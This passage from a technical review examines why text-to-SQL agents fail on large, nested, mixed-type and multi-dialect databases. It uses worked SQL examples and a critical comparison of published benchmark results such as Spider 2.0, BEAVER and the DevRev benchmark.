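Accuracy falls from Spider 1.0 to BIRD, Spider 2.0 and BEAVER as the databases get larger and the questions get harder. Spider 2.0 has far more columns per database than BIRD, but Lei and colleagues also chose much longer queries for it, so comparing the two scores can't separate the effect of the columns from that of the questions.

Comparing benchmarks by column count can be misleading, as BEAVER and Spider 2.0 show. Chen and colleagues count an average of 869 columns per database in BEAVER and 804 in Spider 2.0, yet ReFoRCE scores 11.4% on BEAVER and 62.9% on Spider 2.0. The models differed, but an 8% difference in columns can hardly explain such a large gap. BEAVER also has about twice as many tables per database, and its gold queries are more than twice as long, with an average of 5.7 joins instead of 2.4.

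A better test varies the question and keeps the database the same, which BEAVER allows because its synthetic questions come in different types. ReFoRCE correctly answered 32.0% of the questions with a specialised term but a simple structure, 7.2% of those with a complex structure but no specialised terms, and 5.4% of those with both a specialised term and a complex structure. All three types use the same set of warehouses, so complex questions lowered accuracy by about 25 points with no change in schema size.

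Mishra and colleagues designed ESQ-Bench to measure the effect of schema complexity. They built six synthetic databases in three sizes and wrote 550 questions. The scores below count only queries that ran without an error:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables per database | 10 | 48–52 | 168–177 |
| Links enforced by foreign keys | 100% | 68–72% | 40–43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, schema-linked prompt | 87.4% | 74.9% | 68.7% |
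| GPT-4o, schema-linked prompt | 79.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot prompt | 78.7% | 73.5% | 77.8% |

The databases in the first two rows of scores differ in several ways besides size, so the gap in scores may not be due to size alone. The large databases have fewer declared keys, and more than half of their columns have abbreviated names like ACCT_BAL_AMT_USD. Of the 227 questions for the large databases, 51 include deliberate traps, such as missing values that distort a result, while none of the 95 questions for the small databases do.

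GPT-4o's zero-shot scores don't decline steadily as databases grow, possibly because many queries for the larger databases failed to run and weren't counted. If those were mostly for the hard questions, leaving them out raised the score. In an earlier pilot with 142 questions, GPT-4o scored 75.6% on the small databases and 95.8% on the large ones. The trend therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask and which queries they count.

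Pham and colleagues found a smaller difference when they ran the same agent on two parts of Spider 2.0. The SQLite databases average 14.4 tables, with at most 38, while some of the Snowflake databases have hundreds. With gpt-oss-120b, FlexSQL answered 57.78% of the SQLite questions and 55.15% of the Snowflake ones on the first attempt. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the gap grew to about 7 points. DSR-SQL scored 15 points lower on the Snowflake questions with the larger model but only 2 points lower with the smaller one. The two sets have different questions and SQL dialects, so these gaps don't measure the effect of size either, but they do show that an agent can do almost as well on databases with far more tables.

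To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to ask the same questions of the same data, first in a small database and then after adding irrelevant tables and columns. LiveSQLBench comes fairly close, with a small and a large version. According to the project's code page, bird-bench's *LiveSQLBench* (2025), the newer small version has 22 databases with 11 tables and 91 columns each on average. The large version, released in March 2026, has 18 databases with 54 tables and 986 columns each. However, it isn't clear from the page that the questions are identical, and the large version is also harder because the business rules in its documentation can change from one release to the next.

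LiveSQLBench's March 2026 leaderboard has scores only for the small databases. The top score was 41.60%, by Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding agent OpenHands. The same model scored 70.3% on the tasks that Liu and colleagues adapted from Spider 2.0-Snow, where the databases are much larger. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, and some of LiveSQLBench's tasks involve changing a database instead of querying it. But a database with about ten tables gives an agent few chances to pick the wrong one, so most of the failures on LiveSQLBench must have some other cause.

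## Why are nested and JSON columns harder to query?

An ordinary column holds one value per row, and an agent can usually work out how to use it from its name and type. A nested column can hold a small table in every cell. An agent can misread the contents, follow a wrong path or count a row several times without getting an error message.

It is less clear how much nesting lowers accuracy. Agents have scored lower on questions with nested data, but those questions also differ in other ways, and the largest reported gap comes from a test that probably favours its designers' own system.

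### Lists and records in one cell

Nested columns are built from records and arrays. A record, which BigQuery calls a STRUCT, is a fixed set of named fields, such as a product's name and price. An array is a list of any length. An array of records, or ARRAY[STRUCT] for short, can have several levels of nesting because each record can contain another array.

An agent can use a dot to read a field of a single record. If the shop's sessions table had a record named device, device.browser would return the browser. A dot isn't enough for a list such as page_views, because page_views.page could refer to any page in the list. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the same rule for F1 Query, one of Google's query engines, which has an UNNEST operator for arrays.

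The storage type determines how much the agent can learn from the schema. In BigQuery, the type of page_views lists everything inside it:

```sql
ARRAY<STRUCT<page STRING, products ARRAY<STRING>>>
```

Snowflake users often store nested data as VARIANT, a type that accepts any JSON. JSON is a text format for lists and records. For example, the schema may list a page_views column as VARIANT without describing the pages or products in it. Some tables store JSON in a plain text column, so even the column type doesn't show that the data is structured.

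| | ARRAY[STRUCT] in BigQuery | VARIANT in Snowflake | JSON as text in Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner fields in the schema | Yes, with their types | No | No |
| Reading a field | Dot | Colon and path | Parse the text, then use a path |
| Turning a list into rows | UNNEST | FLATTEN | Parse the text, then use FLATTEN |
| Result of a wrong field name | Error message | Empty value | Empty value |

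The query that counted March sessions with boots used UNNEST twice. On Snowflake, with page_views as a VARIANT, it would look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT s.session_id)
FROM sessions AS s,
     LATERAL FLATTEN(input => s.page_views) AS v,
     LATERAL FLATTEN(input => v.value:products) AS p
WHERE s.date BETWEEN '20260301' AND '20260331'
  AND p.value::STRING = 'Boots';
```

`FLATTEN` puts each element of a list in a column called `value`. The colon starts a path inside that element, and `::STRING` converts the result to text. If the agent wrote `product` instead of `products`, the path would match nothing, `FLATTEN` would produce no rows, and the query would return 0. BigQuery would reject the same mistake because the table's schema lists which fields exist.

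FlexSQL, an agent from Pham and colleagues, can solve a question in Python and then translate the program into SQL. When the translation involves nested or JSON columns, explicit rules require the model to write the full path to a value, match the capitalization of each name, count list positions from zero, and parse JSON text before applying a path to it.

These rules are usually enough. FlexSQL found 93 answers only in Python and translated 90 of them into working SQL. One question it failed on, which none of the models managed in SQL, was to find the second most frequently imported library across Python, R and notebook files. A notebook file is JSON text, so the query has to parse it and extract the code before looking for imports, and Python and R files each need a different method.

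Even a complete schema can hide the names that matter. A newer Google Analytics format stores the details of each event as a list of keys and values, and a gold query that Lei and colleagues published for BigQuery reads it roughly like this:

```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT value.int_value FROM UNNEST(event_params)
   WHERE key = 'ga_session_id') AS session_id,
  (SELECT value.string_value FROM UNNEST(event_params)
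   WHERE key = 'source') AS source
FROM events;
```

The name ga_session_id is stored in the data, so an agent can't find it by reading column names. Its value is a record with separate fields for integers and text. The session ID is stored as an integer, so an agent that reads the text field gets an empty value and no error.

### Looking inside a nested column

Agents usually learn what a column contains from sample rows. This works less well for nested columns because a single cell can be very long. *ReFoRCE* (Deng, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a few rows can be too long for a prompt, and that a small sample may mislead the model if its values are too similar.

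One answer is to shorten the samples. The agent in *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025), DSR-SQL, shows the model up to three values per column and cuts each one off after 50 characters. For the shop's first session, the model would see this:

```
[{page: home, products: []}, {page: footwear, prod
```

It could tell that each page view has a list of products, but not whether a product is a name, a number or another record. Real JSON also puts quotation marks around names, so even less would fit.

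ReFoRCE instead explores the data with more than ten small queries that list the distinct values in columns that look useful. It starts with ordinary columns, then uses FLATTEN to open nested ones. Each query may return at most 100 rows or 500 bytes. This takes extra steps, but the agent can look at one inner field at a time. It can still miss a field that only a few rows have, since JSON doesn't require every record to have the same fields.

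### How flattening changes a total

After the agent finds the right fields, it can still get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose the shop's visits table has two sessions. The customer in session B bought a gift card, which the shop doesn't list as a product.

| session | revenue | products |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | [{name: Boots, price: 20}, {name: Sandals, price: 12}, {name: Socks, price: 5}, {name: Laces, price: 3}] |
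| B | 10 | [] |

The total revenue is 50. Now suppose the owner asks for the total revenue and the number of products sold. The products are in a list, so an agent may flatten the list first and then calculate both numbers:

```sql
SELECT SUM(s.revenue) AS revenue,
       COUNT(*) AS products
FROM visits AS s, UNNEST(s.products) AS p;
```

UNNEST makes a row for every product and copies the session's other values into each one:

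| session | revenue | name | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Boots | 20 |
| A | 40 | Sandals | 12 |
| A | 40 | Socks | 5 |
| A | 40 | Laces | 3 |

The query correctly counts four products but returns a revenue of 160. It counts session A four times, and it drops session B because that session's list is empty.

An agent that notices the missing session may switch to LEFT JOIN UNNEST(s.products), which keeps sessions with empty lists, as OUTER => TRUE does in Snowflake. Session B then gets one row with no product, and the revenue rises to 170. COUNT(*) now returns 5 products, so both numbers are wrong.

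In general, if session i has revenue r<sub>i</sub> and n<sub>i</sub> products, the three totals are:

- true total: Σ r<sub>i</sub>
- after ordinary flattening: Σ r<sub>i</sub> n<sub>i</sub>
- after flattening that keeps empty lists: Σ r<sub>i</sub> max(n<sub>i</sub>, 1)

All three are equal when every session has exactly one product, so an agent that tests its query on a few simple sessions may not notice the problem. Flattening two separate lists makes the problem worse. If session A also had a list of three page views, flattening both lists would produce 12 rows and count its revenue 12 times.

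The correct query doesn't flatten anything:

```sql
SELECT SUM(revenue) AS revenue,
       SUM(ARRAY_LENGTH(products)) AS products
FROM visits;
```

It returns 50 and 4. In Snowflake, the function is ARRAY_SIZE.

Some questions do require the agent to look at individual products. To find the revenue from sessions that included a product costing more than 10, the query can check each list without creating extra rows:

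```sql
SELECT SUM(s.revenue) AS revenue
FROM visits AS s
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM UNNEST(s.products) AS p
  WHERE p.price > 10
);
```

This returns 40. Flattening and filtering would return 80, because both the boots and the sandals cost more than 10.

COUNT(DISTINCT session_id) gave the right number of sessions with boots because every session has its own ID, but adding DISTINCT to the revenue total can give the wrong answer. SUM(DISTINCT revenue) adds each different amount only once, so if sessions A and B had both brought in 40, it would return 40 instead of 80.

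Some totals are still correct after flattening. Adding up price in the flattened table gives 40, the correct value of the products sold, because each price belongs to one product. Adding up a session's revenue in that table is a mistake because the revenue is repeated on each product's row. Agents can make the same mistake without nested data by joining orders to a separate table of order lines. But with nested data, an agent often has to flatten the table before it can read the values at all, and it may then keep using the flattened rows.

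### Evidence from Spider 2.0

When Lei and colleagues first tested their agent on Spider 2.0, it solved 10.34% of the 117 tasks with nested columns and 27.38% of the 430 tasks without them, excluding dbt projects. They think models had trouble understanding what each nested column contained, and they give an example in which this led to a schema linking error.

The comparison doesn't control for database size or question difficulty. The group without nested columns probably includes nearly all the SQLite questions, whose databases are small. The nested tasks can also be hard for reasons unrelated to nesting. For example, the Google Analytics query above is part of an answer to a question about website sessions by marketing channel in December 2020. To answer it, an agent must also read a document that defines 18 channel groups, turn those definitions into text patterns, and combine a month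 of daily tables.

The models in that test are also old. QUVI later scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, missing about 32 of 547 questions. If the Snow version has about as many nested tasks, QUVI got at least 85 of the 117 right, even if all its misses were on nested tasks. The best systems can therefore handle most of this benchmark's nested columns, at least when given a set of business definitions.

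A controlled test would ask the same questions about the same data in two formats. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2025) did this, but with free text instead of nested data. It took ordinary tables, merged some columns into sentences, and tested several methods on both versions. The scores of two methods that write SQL fell from 69.1% to 38.7% and from 69.6% to 24.1%. Language models that read the tables directly lost only 1 to 3 points, though their scores started much lower.

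Data format can therefore matter a great deal even when the content stays the same. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for nested columns, but nesting probably reduces accuracy less than free text does, because JSON keeps its field names and SQL has functions for reading it.

### The DevRev benchmark

The largest reported gap comes from the DevRev benchmark. DevRev is a software company whose platform tracks support tickets, customer accounts and product work. For *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at DevRev, wrote 900 questions for the company's production database, which runs on Snowflake.

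Of the schema's 13,898 fields, 2,036 are ARRAY[STRUCT] fields and another 1,412 are records or other nested fields, with up to four levels of nesting. These counts appear to cover the whole schema, but the questions use only 15 of its 30 main tables.

The nested columns contain many of the links between tables. A ticket has a list called links, and each element contains a type, such as "blocks" or "resolves", and the ID of an issue, a planned improvement or another ticket. An ordinary foreign key always leads to the same table, but to follow one of these links, the agent has to flatten the list, pick the right type of link, and work out which table the ID belongs to.

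Varadharajan and colleagues tested their own system and three others on these questions, all with GPT-5.2 as the main model. One of the three, APEX-SQL, forms hypotheses about the schema and tests them with queries. The table also shows scores on Spider 2.0-Snow. The scores for the other three systems are their best leaderboard results, some of which used different models. The DevRev system's score covers only the 120 questions with public answers.

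| System | DevRev, correct | DevRev, mean judge score | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevRev team's system | 91.7% | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| FlexSQL | 37.1% | 46.4% | 65.45% |
| ReFoRCE | 29.1% | 33.0% | 62.89% |
| APEX-SQL | 27.2% | 47.2% | 73.13% |

Varadharajan and colleagues conclude that the three other systems, though they work in quite different ways, all fail because they can't reason over nested fields and the links inside them. They say the contrast with Spider 2.0-Snow, which they describe as having flat tables, confirms this.

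FlexSQL correctly answered only about 45% of the 139 questions that need the simplest analysis, compared with 34% of the hardest group. Long chains of reasoning therefore don't fully explain the low scores, and nested columns are an obvious possible cause.

### Does Spider 2.0-Snow have nested data?

The contrast between the two benchmarks is informative only if Spider 2.0-Snow lacks nesting. Varadharajan and colleagues write that it contains "essentially no queries that exercise nested-type traversal", yet they also count 6,180 VARIANT columns in it. Many of these columns probably repeat across the daily Google Analytics tables, but VARIANT is the type Snowflake users choose for nested data.

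Other evidence suggests that Spider 2.0-Snow includes questions about nested data. It comes from the same raw data as the BigQuery tasks, which include the UNNEST query above, and a Snowflake version of that query has to open the same lists. Deng and colleagues wrote instructions for nested columns into ReFoRCE and tested it on this benchmark. *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* includes a manual review of 70 failures on Spider 2.0-Snow. One category covers JSON and array columns, where the model tended to write queries as if the tables were flat. The review doesn't give a separate share for this category.

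Another example comes from the DevRev team's own system, which saves rules it learns from its errors. One rule in their paper is to use FLATTEN on "the cpc array". CPC is a patent classification system, so this rule almost certainly comes from Spider 2.0's patent data rather than a database of support tickets.

Spider 2.0-Snow does test nesting, but Varadharajan and colleagues are right that its schema doesn't declare the fields inside its nested columns. They found no ARRAY[STRUCT] columns in it and give its maximum nesting depth as 1. That depth can only refer to what the schema declares, because the Google Analytics data has products inside hits. Undeclared fields are arguably harder for an agent to use, since it has to look at the data to find them. DevRev adds documented fields and lists of links that lead to different tables.

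Only about a fifth of the tasks in Spider 2.0-Snow have nested columns, so a system could fail all of them and still score 79%. The three systems' scores of 63% to 73% therefore don't prove that they can handle nesting. The scores also don't show a simple contrast between flat and nested data.

### Does nesting explain the gap?

Varadharajan and colleagues tested how much their system depends on information about nested fields. For the tables it has chosen, the system normally receives field descriptions, permitted values, sample values, the fields inside nested columns and hints for joins. When they left only column names and types, accuracy fell by 15.0 points, from 91.7% to 76.7%. On questions that need the most varied SQL constructs, it fell by 64.4 points.

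The second number is hard to interpret. A language model rated each question's variety of constructs from its wording, without seeing the schema or any SQL. Flattening is only one of the constructs that count, so a question can get a high rating without involving nested data. Varadharajan and colleagues don't say how many questions are in this group. The overall loss was 135 correct answers, so the group can't have had more than about 210 questions unless accuracy on the others rose. They also removed everything at once, so the loss may have come more from the missing permitted values than from the missing inner fields.

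The system still answered 76.7% of the questions without this information, about twice as many as FlexSQL. Either many questions don't depend on the inner fields, or the system got the information another way, for example from error messages. In both cases, most of the 54.6-point lead over FlexSQL must come from something else.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the team's model wrote a query in a single pass, without the rest of the system, it scored 38.2%, slightly higher than any of the three competing agents. Choosing tables and retrieving their documentation raised the score to 46.6%, and most of the remaining increase came from how the system handles failed queries.

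Varadharajan and colleagues don't say whether the competing systems received the same descriptions, permitted values and lists of inner fields as their own system. This matters because a language model wrote the questions from what appears to be the same documentation that their system uses. The model then rewrote them as if people in six business roles, such as finance manager, were asking, usually without naming any permitted values. For example, a question might be about results by account tier but not list the tiers. A system with the list of values has a clear advantage on such questions, whether or not the column is nested.

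The scoring may also favour the team's system. A query counts as correct only if it first passes automatic checks that are part of that system. One check rejects any query that searches text with LIKE, and another rejects SELECT *, which returns all columns. The team's system can try to repair a query that breaks these rules. The other systems may not have been given the rules, and ReFoRCE uses LIKE-style patterns when it explores a database, so it may also use them in its final queries. Varadharajan and colleagues don't report how many of each system's queries the checks rejected. APEX-SQL has the highest mean judge score of the three but the lowest share of correct answers. This could be because the checks rejected some of its good queries, though there could be other reasons.

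If a query passes the checks and runs, an LLM judge decides whether it answers the question. The judge is GPT-5.2, which also wrote the queries. It is given the question, the query, the schema and the first five rows of the result, but no correct result to compare against. It could easily miss a total of 160 that should have been 50, unless it detected from the SQL that rows were repeated.

The strongest evidence against nesting as the main cause comes from the team's test of planning hints. They added short hints to the 638 questions that ReFoRCE had failed, based on the type of reasoning each question needed. One hint, for example, told the model that the question required several stages and that it should plan them before writing SQL. With the hints, ReFoRCE solved 48.1% of these questions, which raised its total from 29.1% to 63.2%. APEX-SQL rose from 27.2% to 41.4%, and FlexSQL gained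 13.3 points.

A model can't learn which fields are inside a column from advice to plan in stages. Some of the other hints may have mentioned flattening, but ReFoRCE's gain was about the same overall (34.1 points) as on questions about relationships between items (34.9 points), where the nested links matter most. Varadharajan and colleagues attribute the large gain to an initial problem with the SQL dialect, which is surprising because Deng and colleagues designed ReFoRCE's prompts mainly for Snowflake, the system DevRev uses.

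Part of the gain may not come from the hints. The team reran only the failed questions, so the score could rise but not fall. In the QUVI tests described earlier, about a fifth of the tasks switched between right and wrong from one run to the next. ReFoRCE would probably have answered some of its failed questions correctly on a second attempt without hints, and the team doesn't report a control run that tests this.

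Nesting very likely accounts for some of the gap on DevRev, but the published results can't separate its effect from those of documentation, planning, error handling and the scoring rules. Varadharajan and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for questions that need flattening and questions that don't. A better test would give every system the same documentation and ask each question twice, once with nested columns and once with the same data in ordinary tables.

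## How do mixed data types and SQL dialects lead to wrong answers?

An agent can see from a column's type how the database stores a value, but not what the value means. An integer can be a price, a timestamp or a code. If the agent guesses wrong, the database may reject the query, but often the query runs and returns a wrong answer. Database systems also differ in how they compare, convert and round values, so a query that works on one can give a different result on another.

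### Numbers and dates in text columns

Suppose the shop imported two old invoices from a spreadsheet, and the amounts arrived as text:

| invoice | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950.00 |
| 2 | 1,200.00 |

An agent asks for the largest amount and the total:

```sql
SELECT MAX(amount), SUM(amount) FROM invoices;
```

SQLite returns 950.00 and 951. MAX compares text character by character, and 9 comes after 1. SUM reads each value only as far as it looks like a number, so 1,200.00 counts as 1. PostgreSQL would refuse to add up text, but it would return the same wrong maximum. The query has to remove the comma and convert the text first:

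```sql
SELECT MAX(CAST(REPLACE(amount, ',', '') AS REAL)),
       SUM(CAST(REPLACE(amount, ',', '') AS REAL))
FROM invoices;
```

This returns 1,200 and 2,150. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) describes the same mistake with a column of lap speeds stored as text, where a speed of 98 would rank above 218. *LLMSQL* (2025), a corrected version of the older benchmark WikiSQL, also repairs numbers written with commas.

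*Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a column of cryptocurrency transactions with amounts like "$ 1,234.56 USD". A query can strip the symbol, comma and currency code and add up the numbers. But if some rows are in euros, the total will mix two currencies, and nothing in the result will show it.

Dates in text columns cause similar trouble. One BIRD question asks about income that a club received on 9/9/2019, and *DPC* (2026) shows a generated query with this filter:

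```sql
WHERE i.date_received = '9/9/2019'
```

The data stores dates in the form 2019-09-09, so the filter, which uses a different format, matches no rows. Writing the date as '2019-09-09' fixes it. An agent can easily avoid this mistake by looking at a few rows first, if the whole column uses one format.

### Times, units and boundaries

Suppose the shop also records the exact time of each order, in UTC, the international reference time:

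| order_id | amount | placed_at |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 40 | 2026-03-02 10:15 |
| 102 | 25 | 2026-03-05 14:30 |
| 103 | 35 | 2026-03-19 16:40 |
| 104 | 50 | 2026-04-01 01:00 |

A second column, created_us, holds the same times as integers, in microseconds since the start of 1970. The owner wants to know how many orders came in since the start of April, and the agent assumes that the integers are seconds:

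```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE created_us >= 1775001600;
```

In seconds, 1775001600 is midnight on April 1, 2026. In microseconds, it is about half past midnight on January 1, 1970, so the query counts all four orders. If it divides created_us by 1,000,000 before the comparison, it returns 1. Varadharajan and colleagues mention that their agent learned from a failed query to divide the timestamps in TheLook, a sample database of an online clothes shop, by 1,000,000 before converting them. Converting a number in the wrong unit often produces an error or an absurd year, which an agent can notice, but a filter like the one above returns a wrong count with no error.

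Date ranges go wrong in a different way. Suppose the owner asks for the number of orders from March 1 through March 19:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE placed_at BETWEEN TO_TIMESTAMP('2026-03-01')
                    AND TO_TIMESTAMP('2026-03-19');
```

TO_TIMESTAMP turns a date into the first moment of that day. The range therefore ends at midnight, before the order of 16:40 on March 19, and the query returns 2 instead of 3. The safest repair is to stop just before the next day:

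```sql
WHERE placed_at >= '2026-03-01'
  AND placed_at <  '2026-03-20'
```

If orders arrive evenly, this mistake leaves out about 3% of a month's orders and 14% of a week's. A monthly total that is 3% too low looks plausible. A query for a single day would leave out nearly all the orders, and someone would probably notice.

Time zones move the boundary as well. Chloe placed order 104 at 01:00 UTC on April 1, but if the shop is in Toronto, it was still 9 p.m. on March 31 there. On BigQuery, this query adds up the March orders by UTC date:

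```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE DATE(placed_at) BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The query returns 100. With DATE(placed_at, 'America/Toronto'), it returns 150, which is the right total if the shop keeps its books in local time. An agent can't tell from the data which time zone to use, because both totals are correct for some definition of March. Published error counts don't seem to separate time-zone mistakes from others, so it is unclear how often agents make them.

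### Longitude before latitude

People usually give latitude first, but Snowflake's ST_POINT function expects longitude first. One question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query contains the first of these two lines instead of the second:

```sql
ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)   -- western Ukraine
ST_POINT(51.5, 26.75)   -- the Persian Gulf
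```

Both points are valid, so Snowflake doesn't report an error. In San Francisco, swapping longitude and latitude would produce a latitude of −122, which is impossible because latitude only runs from −90 to 90.

Human annotators wrote that gold query. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identified it in an audit of the benchmark, along with four gold queries that cut off the last day of a date range. The annotators were highly proficient in SQL and had colleagues review their work, so skilled people make these mistakes too. The mistakes are easy to make because the wrong query looks natural and runs without an error.

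### Codes and missing values

A code is useful only to someone who knows what it stands for. BIRD's database of California schools has a table of test scores in which some rows describe schools and others describe whole districts. The column rtype tells them apart, with S for school. Suppose an agent wants to count the schools with an average writing score above 499:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM satscores
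WHERE AvgScrWrite > 499;
```

The result also includes any districts above 499. Adding `AND rtype = 'S'` removes them. Jin and colleagues found that BIRD's annotators left this condition out of several gold queries. The benchmark's documentation labels `rtype` as not useful, so an agent that trusted it would make the same mistake.

Integers can be ambiguous in the same way. In DevRev's database, the field descriptions explain whether an integer column is a count or a yes-or-no flag. If an agent mistakes a flag called `escalated` for a count and sums it, it gets the number of tickets escalated at least once, not the number of escalations. Wrong capitalization in a text code can also cause an error. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports queries that returned nothing because the model had not seen the stored values and wrote "clip" instead of "Clip".

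Missing values follow rules of their own. Suppose someone buys from the shop without an account, so the orders table gets a fifth row with no customer_id. The owner asks which customers have never ordered:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders);
```

The right answer is Dev, but the query returns nothing. SQL represents a missing value as NULL, and comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown" instead of true or false. The list of customer IDs now contains an unknown entry, so the database can't confirm that Dev's ID is absent from it. A different construct avoids the problem:

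```sql
SELECT c.name FROM customers AS c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM orders AS o
  WHERE o.customer_id = c.customer_id
);
```

Mishra and colleagues use NOT IN as an example of a plausible wrong answer to questions like this. They also warn against adding up a column without first replacing missing values with zero, but that matters less because SUM skips missing values. The replacement changes the total only when there are no values to add, and on their data both versions gave the same result. The replacement matters more for averages. If a fifth order had no amount, the average of the shop's orders would be 37.5 without the replacement and 30 with it. The correct average depends on whether a missing amount means zero or unknown.

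### Similar functions, different results

SQL has an official standard, but every database system adds to it and departs from it. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, 2026) cites a finding that about 70% of the queries in PostgreSQL's test suite don't work on other systems. The share is surely lower for everyday queries, because test suites cover many rare features.

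Most of these differences cause visible errors. Oracle rejects LIMIT, for instance, and its CONCAT function joins only two pieces of text where MySQL's accepts any number, as Zhang and colleagues note. The dangerous differences are those where both systems accept the query:

| Operation | One system | Another system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 4 | 0 in PostgreSQL | 0.75 in Snowflake |
| round(2.5) | 2 in ClickHouse | 3 in MySQL |
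| Months from January 31 to February 1 | 0 with MySQL's TIMESTAMPDIFF | 1 with Snowflake's DATEDIFF |
| Sorting from highest to lowest | Missing values last in BigQuery | Missing values first in Snowflake |
| Looking for empty text with = '' | Finds it in PostgreSQL | Finds nothing in Oracle, which treats empty text as missing |

To find the shop's largest order, an agent might sort the orders by amount, from highest to lowest, and keep the first row. This works on BigQuery, but Snowflake puts missing amounts first unless the query adds NULLS LAST, so the same query can return an order with no amount.

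Even extracting the year from a date can go wrong. Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026), in *PolySQL*, list four ways to do it in four systems, including YEAR(order_date) in MySQL and strftime('%Y', order_date) in SQLite. MySQL's function returns a number and SQLite's returns text. An agent that carries the MySQL habit over to SQLite might write this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE strftime('%Y', order_date) = 2026;
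```

SQLite doesn't treat the text 2026 and the number 2026 as equal here, so the count is 0. With quotation marks around 2026, the query counts every order.

The order of arguments varies too. BigQuery's DATE_DIFF takes the later date first, while Snowflake's DATEDIFF takes the unit first and then the earlier date. The DevRev system automatically replaces DATE_DIFF with DATEDIFF. The replacement also has to reorder the arguments, because a query with the dates reversed still runs but returns a negative number.

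### The same questions on different systems

Spider 2.0 uses different questions for each database system, so it can't show how much dialects matter. Two studies from 2026 used the same questions on several systems.

Perlitz and colleagues took 300 questions from three benchmarks, copied the SQLite databases to five other systems, and tested 16 models. They report an average drop in accuracy of 10.1% from SQLite to the other systems, but the scores they list give a drop of about 12 percentage points. Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *UniQL*, translated the gold queries for 1,534 BIRD questions from SQLite into 15 other dialects and tested 13 models. They found much smaller differences between the common systems:

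| Average accuracy | SQLite | MySQL | PostgreSQL | Hardest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlitz and colleagues | 48.8% | 37.8% | 37.6% | 34.8% (BigQuery) |
| Gao and colleagues | 46.6% | 46.6% | 43.2% | 29.0% (Teradata) |

The two studies used different models and questions, but the scoring may also explain part of the contrast. Perlitz and colleagues ran the gold query on SQLite and compared its result with the result of the model's query on the other system. A sensible query can fail this comparison if the two systems handle division or sorting differently. Gao and colleagues ran both queries on the same system. Their results suggest that models have little trouble moving from SQLite to MySQL but real difficulty with less common systems such as Teradata and Druid. They didn't test BigQuery or Snowflake.

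Even when averages are similar, results on individual questions can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the study by Gao and colleagues, answered 59.8% of the questions correctly on SQLite. Only a third of those answers were also correct on all 15 other systems. This test is strict, because a question fails if the model gets it wrong on just one system, such as Teradata.

Both studies found that most errors on the common systems were not syntax errors. Perlitz and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right on SQLite but wrong on other systems. They attribute 61% of these failures to logic, such as wrong filters or joins, and only 8% to dialect syntax. Their categories don't quite support their conclusion that a change of dialect impairs the models' reasoning, because the language model that sorted the errors was told to count type mismatches as logic errors, even when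 the database rejected the query. Comparing text with a number would therefore count as a logic error, and an unknown part of the 61% could be the kinds of mistakes described above.

Gao and colleagues used different categories and found that 46% of Sonnet 4.5's errors on SQLite involved values and filters, such as wrong literals, missing values and boundary cases, while less than 1% involved syntax or functions. On Teradata, 57% involved syntax or functions. The models in this study wrote each query once and couldn't look at the data, so an agent would probably avoid some of the value errors and repair many of the rejected queries. According to *HarnessSQL* (2026), small models are much weaker and less consistent outside SQLite, and the problem grows over many steps because each system also has its own commands for listing tables and running queries.

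### Does documentation help?

If agents fail because they don't know a dialect's functions, then giving them the manual should help. Lei and colleagues tested this on Spider 2.0-Lite. About 86% of Spider 2.0's gold queries use functions specific to a dialect, so they picked out the documentation each question needed by hand and added it to the prompt. They used the one-shot method DAIL-SQL with two models:

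| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.68% | 5.85% |
| o1-preview | 12.60% | 9.51% |

For GPT-4o, the difference is one question out of 547. For o1-preview, the table shows a loss of 17 questions, yet Lei and colleagues write that the documentation led to a slight improvement. They may have swapped the two o1-preview numbers, or the sentence may describe only GPT-4o. Even if the numbers are swapped, o1-preview still failed about 87% of the questions when given the right documentation. Lei and colleagues think the models already knew the functions fairly well but had trouble using them to express what the user wanted.

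Zhang and colleagues provide newer evidence, using the model Qwen-3-Max. They turned the manuals of six database systems into a collection of functions and rules, and let their system look up the relevant ones. They also gave it the correct tables and columns, so schema linking could not cause the errors.

| Accuracy | PostgreSQL | SQL Server | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documentation nor repair | 45.9% | 46.7% | 43.2% |
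| Documentation only | 43.2% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| Documentation and repair | 53.3% | 51.7% | 53.4% |

Documentation alone again made little difference. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points when the system could also run its query, use the error message to look up the relevant rule, and check the repaired query against its original plan. Zhang and colleagues didn't test repair without documentation, so the gain may come mostly from the repair.

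With both a manual and error messages, at least 98% of the queries ran on each of the three systems, but only a little over half returned the gold result. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to ambiguous questions and to a scoring method that accepts only one output format, problems that neither a manual nor an error message would have fixed.

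## Which agent designs and which added information reduce the errors?

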